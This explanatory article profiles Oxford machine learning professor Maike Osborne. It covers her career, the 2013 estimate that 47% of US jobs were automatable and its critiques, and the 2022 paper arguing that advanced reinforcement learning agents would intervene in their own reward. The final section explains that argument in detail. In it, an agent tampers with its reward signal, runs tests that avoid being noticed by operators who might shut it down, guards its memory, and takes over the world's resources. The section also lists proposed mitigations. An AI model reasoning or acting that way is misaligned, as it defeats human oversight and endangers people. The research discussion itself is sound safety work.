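# Maike Osborne: from the Frey–Osborne automation study to warnings of human extinction

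## Who Osborne is and what she said about AI before 2022

Maike Osborne is a professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford. She works on statistical methods that let a computer learn from data and estimate the uncertainty in its conclusions. For more than a decade, she has also written and testified about how AI might affect society. Her earlier works and the transcript of her evidence to Parliament appear under the name Michael Osborne.

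Her public reputation rests mostly on a few episodes. In September 2013 she and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey released a working paper, *The Future of Employment*, estimating that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. In 2022 she joined Michael Cohen, whose Oxford doctorate she supervised, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in arguing that advanced artificial agents would seize control of their own reward. In January 2023 she told a House of Commons committee that a catastrophic outcome from AI was realistic. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported that at least one MP, Aaron Bell, was sceptical.

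Osborne's statements before the 2022 paper, and who she made them to, help show whether she changed her mind between 2013 and 2023 or added a worry about human extinction to her earlier one about job losses. If she had dismissed the danger of extinction in, say, 2015, that would suggest she changed her mind. If she had already been warning of it then, her later statements would look like a more forceful version of the same view.

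### Career

Osborne earned degrees in mathematics and physics (2002) and in mechanical engineering (2005) at the University of Western Australia, then a doctorate at Oxford in 2010, according to a biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. Oxford made her an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2019. The University of Oxford's *Meeting the needs of society with AI* reports that she got into AI because she read too much science fiction as a child.

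Her technical work is Bayesian. A Bayesian method starts from an explicit degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it by the rules of probability as data come in, so it gives both an answer and a measure of confidence in it. Two of her specialities apply this idea to computation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or resources, using a probabilistic model of the results so far to choose the next trial. Probabilistic numerics, in the definition on her University of Oxford department page, is "the study of numerical methods as learning algorithms". For example, when a computer approximates an integral, a probabilistic numerical method uses each evaluation as evidence about the true value and estimates how far off the approximation may be. Osborne and her colleagues have used such methods to search for planets around other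 stars, to study how pigeons navigate, and to help self-driving cars detect when roadworks have made their maps wrong.

In 2016 she and her Oxford colleague Stephen Roberts founded Mind Foundry, which sells this kind of machine learning to organisations whose decisions have serious consequences. The Lifeboat Foundation describes the company's aim as augmenting human intelligence, "not to automate it away". That aim doesn't contradict the 47% estimate, because Frey and Osborne could estimate what machines were able to do without wanting it done.

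In January 2015, Osborne joined the Oxford Martin School, a centre for research on global problems, as lead researcher on its Programme on Technology and Employment. She later directed the programme with Frey. ELLIS Oxford, a machine learning network, lists co-director of the school's AI Governance Initiative among her current posts.

### Terms

A job is *automatable* if computer-controlled equipment could technically do its tasks, whether or not any employer adopts the equipment. In 2013, Frey and Osborne called such jobs "computerisable".

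Their estimate used a *Gaussian process classifier*, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and gives each new case a probability of belonging to a class. Suppose that every occupation is a list of numbers $x$ recording how much dexterity, persuasion and so on it requires, and that people have labelled some occupations as automatable and others as not. The method assumes that each occupation has a hidden score $f(x)$. Before any labels are taken into account, the scores of any finite set of occupations follow a joint normal distribution. A function $k(x, x')$ sets how closely the scores of two occupations are correlated, with a strong correlation between similar occupations and almost none between very different ones. A squashing function such as $\sigma(f) = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to scores that agree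 with the labels, and the weighted average of $\sigma(f)$ is the probability that a new occupation is automatable, as the labellers understood the term. An occupation much like several that people labelled automatable gets a probability near 1. One that resembles nothing in the labelled set stays near its starting probability, which is one half if the initial assumptions favour neither class.

The 2022 paper concerns a different kind of learning. In *reinforcement learning* a program, usually called an agent, tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and learns to choose actions that bring more of it. In the common textbook version it maximises the expected value of

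$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The reward is the designer's stand-in for what the designer wants, and it has to reach the program through something physical: a sensor, a memory cell, a person pressing a button. In chess nobody worries about the difference between winning the game and receiving the 1. The 2022 argument is about agents for which that difference would matter a great deal.

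In 2023, Cohen defined *superhuman AI* to the committee as AI that does better than people at nearly every task. A chess program that beats every human player is not superhuman in this sense, because it can only play chess.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that all humans die. *Existential risk* also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral significance to extinction. Someone can therefore think existential risk is high and extinction risk somewhat lower, so it matters which of the two a speaker means.

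### 2013 to 2021: the company she kept and the subject she spoke on

Osborne was already in contact with researchers on extinction risk when the 2013 working paper came out. In its acknowledgements, she and Frey thanked fifteen people for their suggestions. Some were economists, including Claudia Goldin and David Dorn, but at least five had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's conference document *The Future of AI* (2015) list the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the centre's founding director, Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and Anders Sandberg as researchers there, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its former senior academic manager. Dewey's fellowship was in "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". The biographies date from January 2015, sixteen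 months after the paper, so some of these affiliations, other than Bostrom's, may be newer than the acknowledgement.

Frey and Osborne also thanked Osborne's department and the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology for hosting a workshop called "Machines and Employment". Bostrom had also founded the programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had managed it. The Future of Humanity Institute's website lists Frey and Osborne's paper.

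So the most famous estimate of job automation took shape partly among people who were thinking about machine superintelligence (Bostrom's book of that name came out the following year). But Frey and Osborne took their question from John Maynard Keynes's prediction of technological unemployment, and authors thank people whose views they don't share, so the acknowledgements don't make it a paper about superintelligence. They do show that Osborne didn't first meet these researchers, or their subject, through Cohen.

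In January 2015 she attended the conference in Puerto Rico whose participants the list describes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, had gathered Bostrom, Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and many academics to discuss where AI was heading. At the end of that year, Conn (2015) recalled in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers had been worried about safety when the year began.

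An open letter followed on 11 January 2015, going by the date on Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). Osborne is among the prominent signatories of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories called for research to make AI safe as well as capable, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The 2022 paper addresses more or less the same problem. But the letter mentions only "potential pitfalls" and never extinction, and its signatories include both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who has long ridiculed the idea. Since both of them could sign it, Osborne's signature is little evidence of what she believed about that risk.

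What Osborne wrote alone is a better guide to her views. In September 2015 she spoke in London at an event on AI policy with Bostrom, the philosopher Huw Price, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Afterwards the organisers asked Osborne and Russell for short pieces on the potential and risks of future AI, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Exchange* (2015). Osborne's piece is entirely about work. She wrote that algorithms are cheap and getting cheaper, and that they will free hospital beds and prevent road accidents but also threaten jobs in logistics, sales and clerical work. She put 47% of American jobs and 35% of British ones at high risk "over the next few decades", with already vulnerable workers the most exposed. She did not expect new industries to replace the lost jobs quickly, since those created in the 21st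 century employed only 0.5% of the US workforce. She wanted policymakers to ensure that everyone shared in the prosperity.

Russell's text, directly below Osborne's, covered the other half of the subject. He argued that a superintelligent AI would not share human goals by default, and that many harmless-sounding goals would give it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. If told to calculate digits of pi, for example, it might turn the Earth into a computer. Osborne put her name to a closely related argument in 2022.

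Her emphasis later shifted on a smaller point, bias. In 2015 she praised algorithms for "avoiding the biases that taint human decision making". The university's later profile of her lists biased decisions by AI among the harms that concern her.

The same division of labour appeared in December 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. Osborne, Shanahan and the Cambridge researcher Adrian Weller organised a symposium on the social effects of their field, co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2015, *NIPS Symposium 2015*). The programme in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015) lists each organiser as the moderator of one panel. Osborne's panel was on near-term issues: economics, law, privacy and perhaps military uses. Shanahan's was on whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and Weller's was on the research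 that would be needed if it did.

Osborne had therefore helped to organize a public debate about long-term danger, which Krakovna (2015) describes in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, arguing that nobody can predict anything five years out. Shanahan replied that if the future is so uncertain, nobody can rule out general AI within twenty years either. Shane Legg of DeepMind wanted work on containing AI systems and ensuring that people can interrupt them. Krakovna records no opinion of Osborne's on any of this.

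Through 2016 she kept to the subject of employment. The notice for her Oxford lecture in February, in Interesting Talks' *Algorithms among us* (2016), described a talk on tasks and jobs that machines could do faster and more cheaply. In Robohub's *Automation and Employment* (2016), an interview released two days later, she discussed new kinds of jobs, education, and how society might spread the wealth. On 28 June she gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which would also hear her speak about AI catastrophe in 2023, for its inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists the other witnesses as a professor of learning with digital technologies and a senior partner at Deloitte, so the panel seems to have been chosen to discuss skills and work. The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that the inquiry also received her research with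 Frey as evidence on the British workforce.

She sat on a parliamentary commission on the future of work in 2017, and in 2018 on a working group on labour and the economy at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit. She also held an associate fellowship from 2017 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, whose subject was broader than work.

The nearest thing to an exception came at the end of 2018, when Osborne appeared on two episodes of an Oxford podcast, which the University of Oxford dates to 22 October and 12 December. The October episode was about jobs. The December one was the University of Oxford's *What does AI mean for the future of humanity* (2018), and its advertised questions included whether AI could present "an extreme, or even an existential threat to our future". The other guests, Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, both came from the Centre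 for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. The published description introduces Osborne as the guest who had previously discussed work, and it doesn't include her answer. But she had agreed to spend an hour discussing the question in public more than three years before the reward paper.

Osborne's near-silence on extinction up to then is probably weak evidence of what she thought about it. Organisers kept inviting her as an expert on jobs, so she talked about jobs, and several of these events included another participant who was better known for discussing extinction. Her silence is equally consistent with thinking the danger remote and with thinking it serious but leaving it to Bostrom and Russell. An undated University of Oxford profile from her years as an associate professor doesn't settle the question either. In it she said that machine learning must "manage the enormous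 societal consequences" of becoming a general-purpose technology, which is compatible with both views.

The Future of Life Institute asks the researchers in its safety community why they care about AI existential safety. In her current reply, Osborne writes that AI "presents a real existential threat", but the reply is undated and replaced an older one. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of her appears to paraphrase the older reply. It describes safety in technical terms, with algorithms that estimate their own errors, detect when a task is beyond them, and stop or proceed with caution. This explains her research rather than her reasons for caring about existential safety, so it doesn't show whether she was already writing of an existential threat. The biography is also little help in dating the replies. It mentions her 2019 promotion and calls Twitter "X", a name the company adopted in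 July 2023, so someone edited at least part of it after the reward paper and the testimony were both public.

There is no known statement dated from 2013 to 2021 in which Osborne warns of human extinction from AI, dismisses the possibility, or describes changing her mind about it.

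## The 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk

Osborne's standing as an expert on work came largely from his and Frey's estimate that 47% of US jobs, roughly 65 million, were at high risk of automation. Frey later told the podcast SuperDataScience that they had not expected the "media storm" that followed. Their method makes clear that the estimate was not a forecast of mass unemployment, though many readers took it for one.

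### From 70 labels to one percentage

Economists had mostly assumed that computers could replace people only at routine tasks, which a programmer can reduce to rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had removed that limit. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to write rules for. In 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task that didn't involve one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence and social intelligence. They expected these bottlenecks to last for a decade or two.

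To find out which jobs depended on the bottlenecks, Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0). An occupation got a 1 only if the labellers thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming that the relevant data existed. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 occupations with a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and loan officers. Surgeons, plumbers, judges and waiters were among those with a 0.

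Frey and Osborne then described every occupation with nine ratings from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each occupation involves. Eight give the level of an ability the job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates at speed requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level. The ninth gives how often people work in cramped spaces. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 100, for the occupations they classed as low, medium and high risk.

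| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
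| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier to learn how the ratings related to the labels. To test it, they trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model.

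That is a good result, but it only shows that the labels follow a pattern in the ratings. If the labellers all made the same mistake about accountants, a classifier could copy it and still do well. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that the labels could be wrong, and treated each one as a noisy measurement of whether an occupation is truly automatable, which nobody can check until someone automates it.

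Finally, they trained the classifier on all 70 labels and used it to score 702 occupations, covering 97% of US employment. These included the 70 labelled occupations, some of which received scores far from their labels. Waiters were labelled 0 but scored 0.94, and city and intercity bus drivers were labelled 1 but scored 0.67.

To get from 702 scores to a headline, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk above 0.7 and low risk below 0.3. If occupation $i$ has $n_i$ workers and a score of $p_i$, the share of workers at or above a cut-off $c$ is

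$$S(c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,p_i \ge c} n_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

With $c = 0.7$ they got 47%. Another 19% of employment was at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Forty are in an occupation with a score of 0.9, twenty in one with 0.6, and forty in one with 0.1. The share at high risk is 40%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises that share to 60%, even though neither the machines nor the scores have changed. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses. All forty workers in the first occupation might keep their jobs for decades because the machines cost too much or the law requires a human.

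The 47% estimate is just as sensitive to the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated it without the self-employed and got 64.2% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31.2% with a cut-off of 0.9. Nothing in the method favours 0.7 over either of these cut-offs.

### What Frey and Osborne claimed for it

Frey and Osborne wrote in the 2013 paper that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and did not count any new jobs that automation might create. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They compared it to an assessment someone might have made in 1900, when over 40% of the workforce was in agriculture. That share is now below 2%, so a claim that technology could take over 47% of existing jobs doesn't look outlandish.

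Frey and Osborne were right that they had never forecast unemployment. Their 2018 claim that they had given no timeline is harder to accept. In 2013 they had called the high-risk jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They had also suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations going "relatively soon". Few occupations scored in the middle, so they expected a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a plateau, then a second wave once engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think the lack of middle scores is probably an artefact of the statistical method and the nearly even split of the labels. In any case, a 90% chance that a job is automatable does not indicate when it will be automated. Still, readers who expected upheaval by the 2030s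 after reading the 2013 paper had some reason to.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The main objection is that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeping clerk in the United States the same score, 0.98. But Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) reported in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, who scored 0.92, the figure was 4%.

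Arntz and her colleagues therefore scored individual workers. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey in which adults report what they do at work, and matched each American respondent to the 2013 scores. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so several scores fitted each person, and an iterative procedure gave most weight to the one that best matched that person's answers. They then estimated how the scores varied with people's tasks, education, income, sex and other characteristics, and used this to predict a new score for every worker. Only 9% of American workers scored 0.7 or above. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Researchers who had applied the 2013 scores directly to German occupations had got 59%.

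Suppose that only ten of the forty workers in the invented economy's first occupation do mostly automatable tasks. The other thirty spend much of the day on tasks no machine can do, so their scores fall below the high-risk threshold. The share at high risk drops from 40% to 10%.

Two OECD researchers, Nedelkoska and Quintini, then tried to stay closer to the 2013 study. Their *Automation, skills use and training* (2018) also scored individual workers in PIAAC and built on the 2013 expert labels, but it used finer occupational categories and tied its estimate to the bottlenecks the experts had identified. Across 32 countries, 14% of jobs scored above 0.7, equivalent to more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). A further 32% scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The 14% is an international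 average, though, and the figure to compare with 47% is the US one, which Hyee gives as 10% in a later OECD report.

Osborne and Frey replied to both studies in April 2018. They objected that Arntz and her colleagues had used workers' characteristics as inputs, so that a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi counts as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. The complaint is fair, but as they acknowledged, it doesn't apply to Nedelkoska and Quintini. They also doubted that tasks vary enough within an occupation to explain the gap, since a cashier's work is much the same everywhere. They added that where tasks do vary, employers can change the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different things depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries ended up with tractors. This seems their best argument, because the task-based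 studies take today's organisation of work as given, and employers have often reorganised work in order to automate it.

Coelli and Borland think nobody should rely on the 2013 scores, but they too doubt that variation within occupations explains the 9%. They attribute most of the difference between the estimates to the survey, which sorted Americans into just 39 occupational groups and so obscured differences between jobs. In the invented economy, if a survey groups the forty workers at 0.9 with the forty at 0.1, and asks too little about their tasks to separate them, a model will give all eighty about 0.5. The share at high risk then falls from 40% to zero, although nobody's work has changed.

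So the 9% is probably too low as a correction to the 47%. But that doesn't make the 47% right, because bookkeepers still have to attend meetings and, more seriously, all of these estimates depend on the same 70 labels. Osborne and Frey made this point themselves when they claimed that their model predicted labels not used to train it better than the OECD's did. That test is a reasonable way to choose between two models, but it can't reveal an error in the labels.

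Some of the labels do look doubtful. Accountants and auditors got a 1, although their listed tasks include interviewing staff, advising managers and designing financial controls. Coelli and Borland also object to the assumption that the data already exist, because in many skilled jobs collecting the information is much of the work. Their most awkward finding is that high-risk jobs need more dexterity than low-risk ones, as the table shows. They should need less if dexterity, the first bottleneck, protects a job from automation. Coelli and Borland trace this mainly to the hand labels, in which dexterity made no detectable difference.

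### Employment since 2013

Coelli and Borland also compared the scores with employment growth in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and about 10.9% in the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. Employment in an occupation with a score of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a score of 0, a statistically significant difference.

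But most of it disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for an older classification, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, and the other three groups by 11 or 12%. With those categories in the model, the 2013 scores added no detectable explanatory power. This counts against Frey and Osborne more than the overall growth does, because they had argued that the routine categories were no longer adequate. The largest miss that Coelli and Borland mention is personal care aides, who had a score of 0.74 but whose numbers rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

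An international comparison supports the same conclusion. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, found that employment had grown in all 21 countries they studied from 2012 onwards. Within countries, it grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. Countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 had faster growth afterwards, according to the OECD's summary of the research, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*. Georgieff and Milanez used the OECD's task-based measure of risk, as Marrison notes, so their study tests the 2013 scores only indirectly. They did find worse prospects for clerical workers, one of the groups that Frey and Osborne had expected to be affected first.

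Slower growth in high-risk jobs is consistent with the scores carrying some information, but it is much less than those jobs disappearing. Frey and Osborne can answer that they estimated what machines could do, and that employment depends on much else. That is true, but it also means that no one could use employment figures to prove them wrong. Both comparisons also cover years before ChatGPT, and "a decade or two" from 2013 runs to 2033.

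### The reappraisal after generative AI

By 2023, language models could write essays and code, and image generators could do some of the work of designers. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. They revisited the three bottlenecks, withdrew some of their claims about two, and kept the third.

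They also claimed an early success. In 2013 fashion models had scored 0.98, one of the highest and oddest scores on the list. Frey and Osborne now defended it as a glimpse of generative AI, since a few years later companies were producing digital models "en masse". That did happen, but it is little evidence for the method, because the score came from nine ratings of dexterity, creativity and social skill, none of which measures whether a picture can replace a person. Osborne and Frey had made a similar argument about waiters in 2018. They cited the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain with no waiters, as proof that the classifier had been right and the human labellers wrong, but one chain is weak evidence about such a widespread occupation.

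The reappraisal lists software engineers among the jobs that the 2013 study had found to be at low risk, along with journalists, scientists and architects. But in the 2013 paper itself, Frey and Osborne had written that "the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable", because algorithms could learn from big databases of code to write programs themselves. Their expert judgement produced a very good forecast, more accurate than that of their classifier, which used only the nine ratings.

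Frey and Osborne changed their view of social intelligence more. In 2013 they had treated tasks that need it, such as persuading or negotiating, as beyond automation. By 2023 they accepted that if people can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it too, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to vanish. They still saw protection in work done in person and in relationships built over years, where trust matters and a model that makes things up could lose a company its customers.

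They conceded that AI could do creative work by recombining existing styles and ideas, and that the results could sell, but they thought it could not make conceptual leaps. It might write another Batman plot, but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. They reasoned that a machine needs something to optimise, such as the score in a game, and nobody could have specified in advance what would make Marcel Duchamp's urinal a work of art. This is a better argument than the one from nine ratings, though it covers far fewer jobs. Most people employed to be creative produce work closer to a Batman sequel than to *The Seventh Seal*.

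Frey and Osborne largely kept their earlier assessment of manual work. Robots had advanced mainly in places that engineers could simplify for them, such as warehouses and mines. Mistakes in traffic can also kill people, which makes them more serious than errors in generated text, such as an invented footnote.

Frey and Osborne also changed their minds about who would be affected. In 2013 they had expected computerisation to fall mainly on low-wage, low-skill workers. In 2023 they described white-collar workers under pressure, and they expected lower pay more than lost jobs. They compared this to what happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets less valuable, and more people could drive for a living. Research that Frey had worked on found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10% when Uber entered a city. Language models might do the same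 to writers and designers by helping average ones compete with better ones. A short public version of the argument was titled *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*.

Their forecast about the technology itself has held up least well. Frey and Osborne doubted that developers could find much more training data or would spend much more on computing, and suggested that the limit of what language models could do "may not be too far from current models". The best model at the time was GPT-4, and models have since far surpassed it, especially in programming and mathematics. They had qualified the forecast with the phrase "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and since some of the later progress came from new training methods, it is debatable whether that condition held. Osborne published this cautious assessment in the same year that she told MPs a catastrophic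 outcome from AI was realistic. She evidently thought there could be reason to worry about more advanced systems even if GPT-4 was not close to replacing most workers.

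## The 2022 argument that advanced agents would take over their own reward

A year before that reappraisal, Osborne co-wrote *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). The paper argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably engage in reward intervention, taking control of the process that delivers its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Cohen was the lead author and Osborne the third.

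Their abstract describes this as a problem of communication. If people send an agent a large reward because they like something about the world, and leave the agent to work out what, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

The paper concludes that the consequences would be catastrophic. Most of the detailed public explanation comes from Cohen, in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* and the prize essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Osborne took no part in the interview and did not co-write the essay, so she may not share all of the reasoning in them.

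### The box and the camera

Cohen starts by assuming away the familiar problem that designers may reward the wrong thing. In the thought experiment, a magic box always accurately displays how good the world is, compared with how good it could be, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete description of how the real world works, so it has to learn a world-model, which is a model of how its actions affect its observations and reward.

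Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen so far, one in which reward equals the number on the box and one in which it equals whatever number the camera sees. An agent acting on the box model will try to improve the world, but one acting on the camera model could do as well by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a procedure for choosing actions that does what the sentence means, though he didn't think it impossible. That answer is now dated, since people routinely direct AI agents with written instructions. But developers get models to follow instructions partly by rewarding them for it, and that reward also has to arrive through something physical, so the ambiguity could return there.

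One of the hosts suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and marking those rewards as not real, for example with a button. Cohen replied that the camera model would still fit the training data if it were amended slightly, so that reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He thought enough measures like this might make the camera model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to look into it.

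### Six assumptions

Cohen and his co-authors need six assumptions about advanced agents to get from two world-models to a catastrophe. The first is that such an agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does. Cohen gives the example of an agent that treats depression, which could hardly outdo a human therapist without forming ideas about what was causing the patient's depression. Without this assumption, the agent might never think of the camera model.

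The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding when information is worth the effort of getting. This gives the agent a reason to test its hypotheses by experiment. Cohen doesn't think the assumption has to hold, because he has designed a theoretical agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

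Third, the agent must not begin with an overwhelming bias against the camera model. Cohen concedes that a chess program probably would have one. A world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a world with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. An agent that does useful work in the real economy already has to model computers and cameras, so the camera model adds little complexity.

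The fourth assumption is that a test takes little effort. Here the agent only needs to put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera and see which number it gets.

An invented example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the camera model, $r$ the reward it now earns per step, $r'$ what it could earn by intervening, and $T$ the number of steps it has left. If a test costs $c$, it is worth running when

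$$p\,(r' - r)\,T > c.$$

Suppose the agent gives the camera model a 10% chance of being right, earns 0.6 per step, and could earn 1.0 if the model is right. Over 10,000 steps, the expected gain from the test is 0.1 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 400. If the test takes one step, the agent gives up 0.6 in reward. With only one step left to benefit from the answer, the expected gain is 0.04, so the agent should not run the test. The break-even point is 15 steps.

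With the same numbers, the third assumption requires little, since over 10,000 steps the test is worth running even if the agent gives the camera model a chance of only one in 6,000. But the agent may lose much more than one step by testing. If there were more than about a 6% chance that the operators would notice and switch it off for good, it would do better not to try. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that avoid this risk.

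Once the agent runs the test, its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box model. From then on it picks actions that keep a high number in front of the camera. It still has to account for people, who would shut it down if they noticed. One of the hosts objected that hacking its own memory would be easier than taking over the world. Cohen agreed that the agent might do that, but said it would then need to protect the memory cell for the same reason.

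According to Cohen, the agent would never stop trying to make its reward more certain. It would act to raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, for example by building defences against comets. In a summary for general readers in The Decoder, which Osborne did not co-write, Cohen and Hutter concluded that people would end up competing with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

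Under the last two assumptions, the agent could enter that competition and would win it. The fifth is that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve something if nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument ruling it out. Here, that means taking over the world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. Cohen doesn't think other AIs could protect us, because they too would gain from controlling their reward, and the stronger agent could offer to secure theirs along with its own.

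The sixth assumption is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". The fifth seems much more doubtful. Nobody can prove a takeover impossible, which is a reason for caution but not much evidence that a particular agent, with particular tools, could carry one out.

### Ways out

The abstract names five approaches that might avoid the problem, though the authors had concerns about all of them. The one that follows most directly from the example is *myopia*, which means building agents that care only about the next few rewards. An agent with an hour left has little reason to use it for a takeover. Cohen worries about how short-sighted the agent would have to be. If it could break the clock that ends the hour, for example, the safe limit would depend on how long it takes to break a clock. He has also proposed sealing a short-sighted agent in a room with its human operator and having it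 optimise only the rewards it gets before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for anything outside. Many developers, however, will want agents that plan for the long term.

*Imitation learning* trains a program to predict what a person would do and then do it. Cohen would like developers to go no further than this. He reasons that no human has ever taken over the world, so a good imitator would be making an egregious error if it did. Other safety researchers are less sure that imitators are safe. A more practical problem is that companies want systems that outperform people.

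*Quantilization* is a compromise between imitating and maximising. The program learns to imitate a person, then restricts itself to the best-scoring fraction $q$ of what that person might do. If the imitator gives an action probability $a$, the program takes it with probability at most $a/q$. If $q$ is one tenth, something a person would do once in a million times happens at most once in 100,000. But if $q$ is one in a trillion, the limit for the same action is above 1 and rules nothing out. Cohen worries that a sensible imitator in an unfamiliar situation gives small probabilities to many strange actions, only because it can't exclude them. A quantilizer with a small enough $q$ could choose any of these, and would in effect be maximising again.

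A *risk-averse* agent considers many plausible world-models and judges each plan by its worst outcome in any of them. Anything radically new, such as killing everyone, looks bad in at least one model. When every option looks bad, the agent hands over to a human mentor and learns from what happens. Cohen showed in theory that such an agent would eventually do at least as well as its mentor. Designers could let it outperform the mentor by more if they made it less pessimistic, but this would also reduce the protection.

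That leaves *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent watches what people do, infers their goals, and pursues them. Cohen thinks this mostly shifts the problem rather than solving it. The agent sees people's actions only as records entered into a machine, so it may infer that people acted in order to have such records entered. It could then take over the machine and keep entering them. He allows that an agent may find this explanation less plausible than the camera model.

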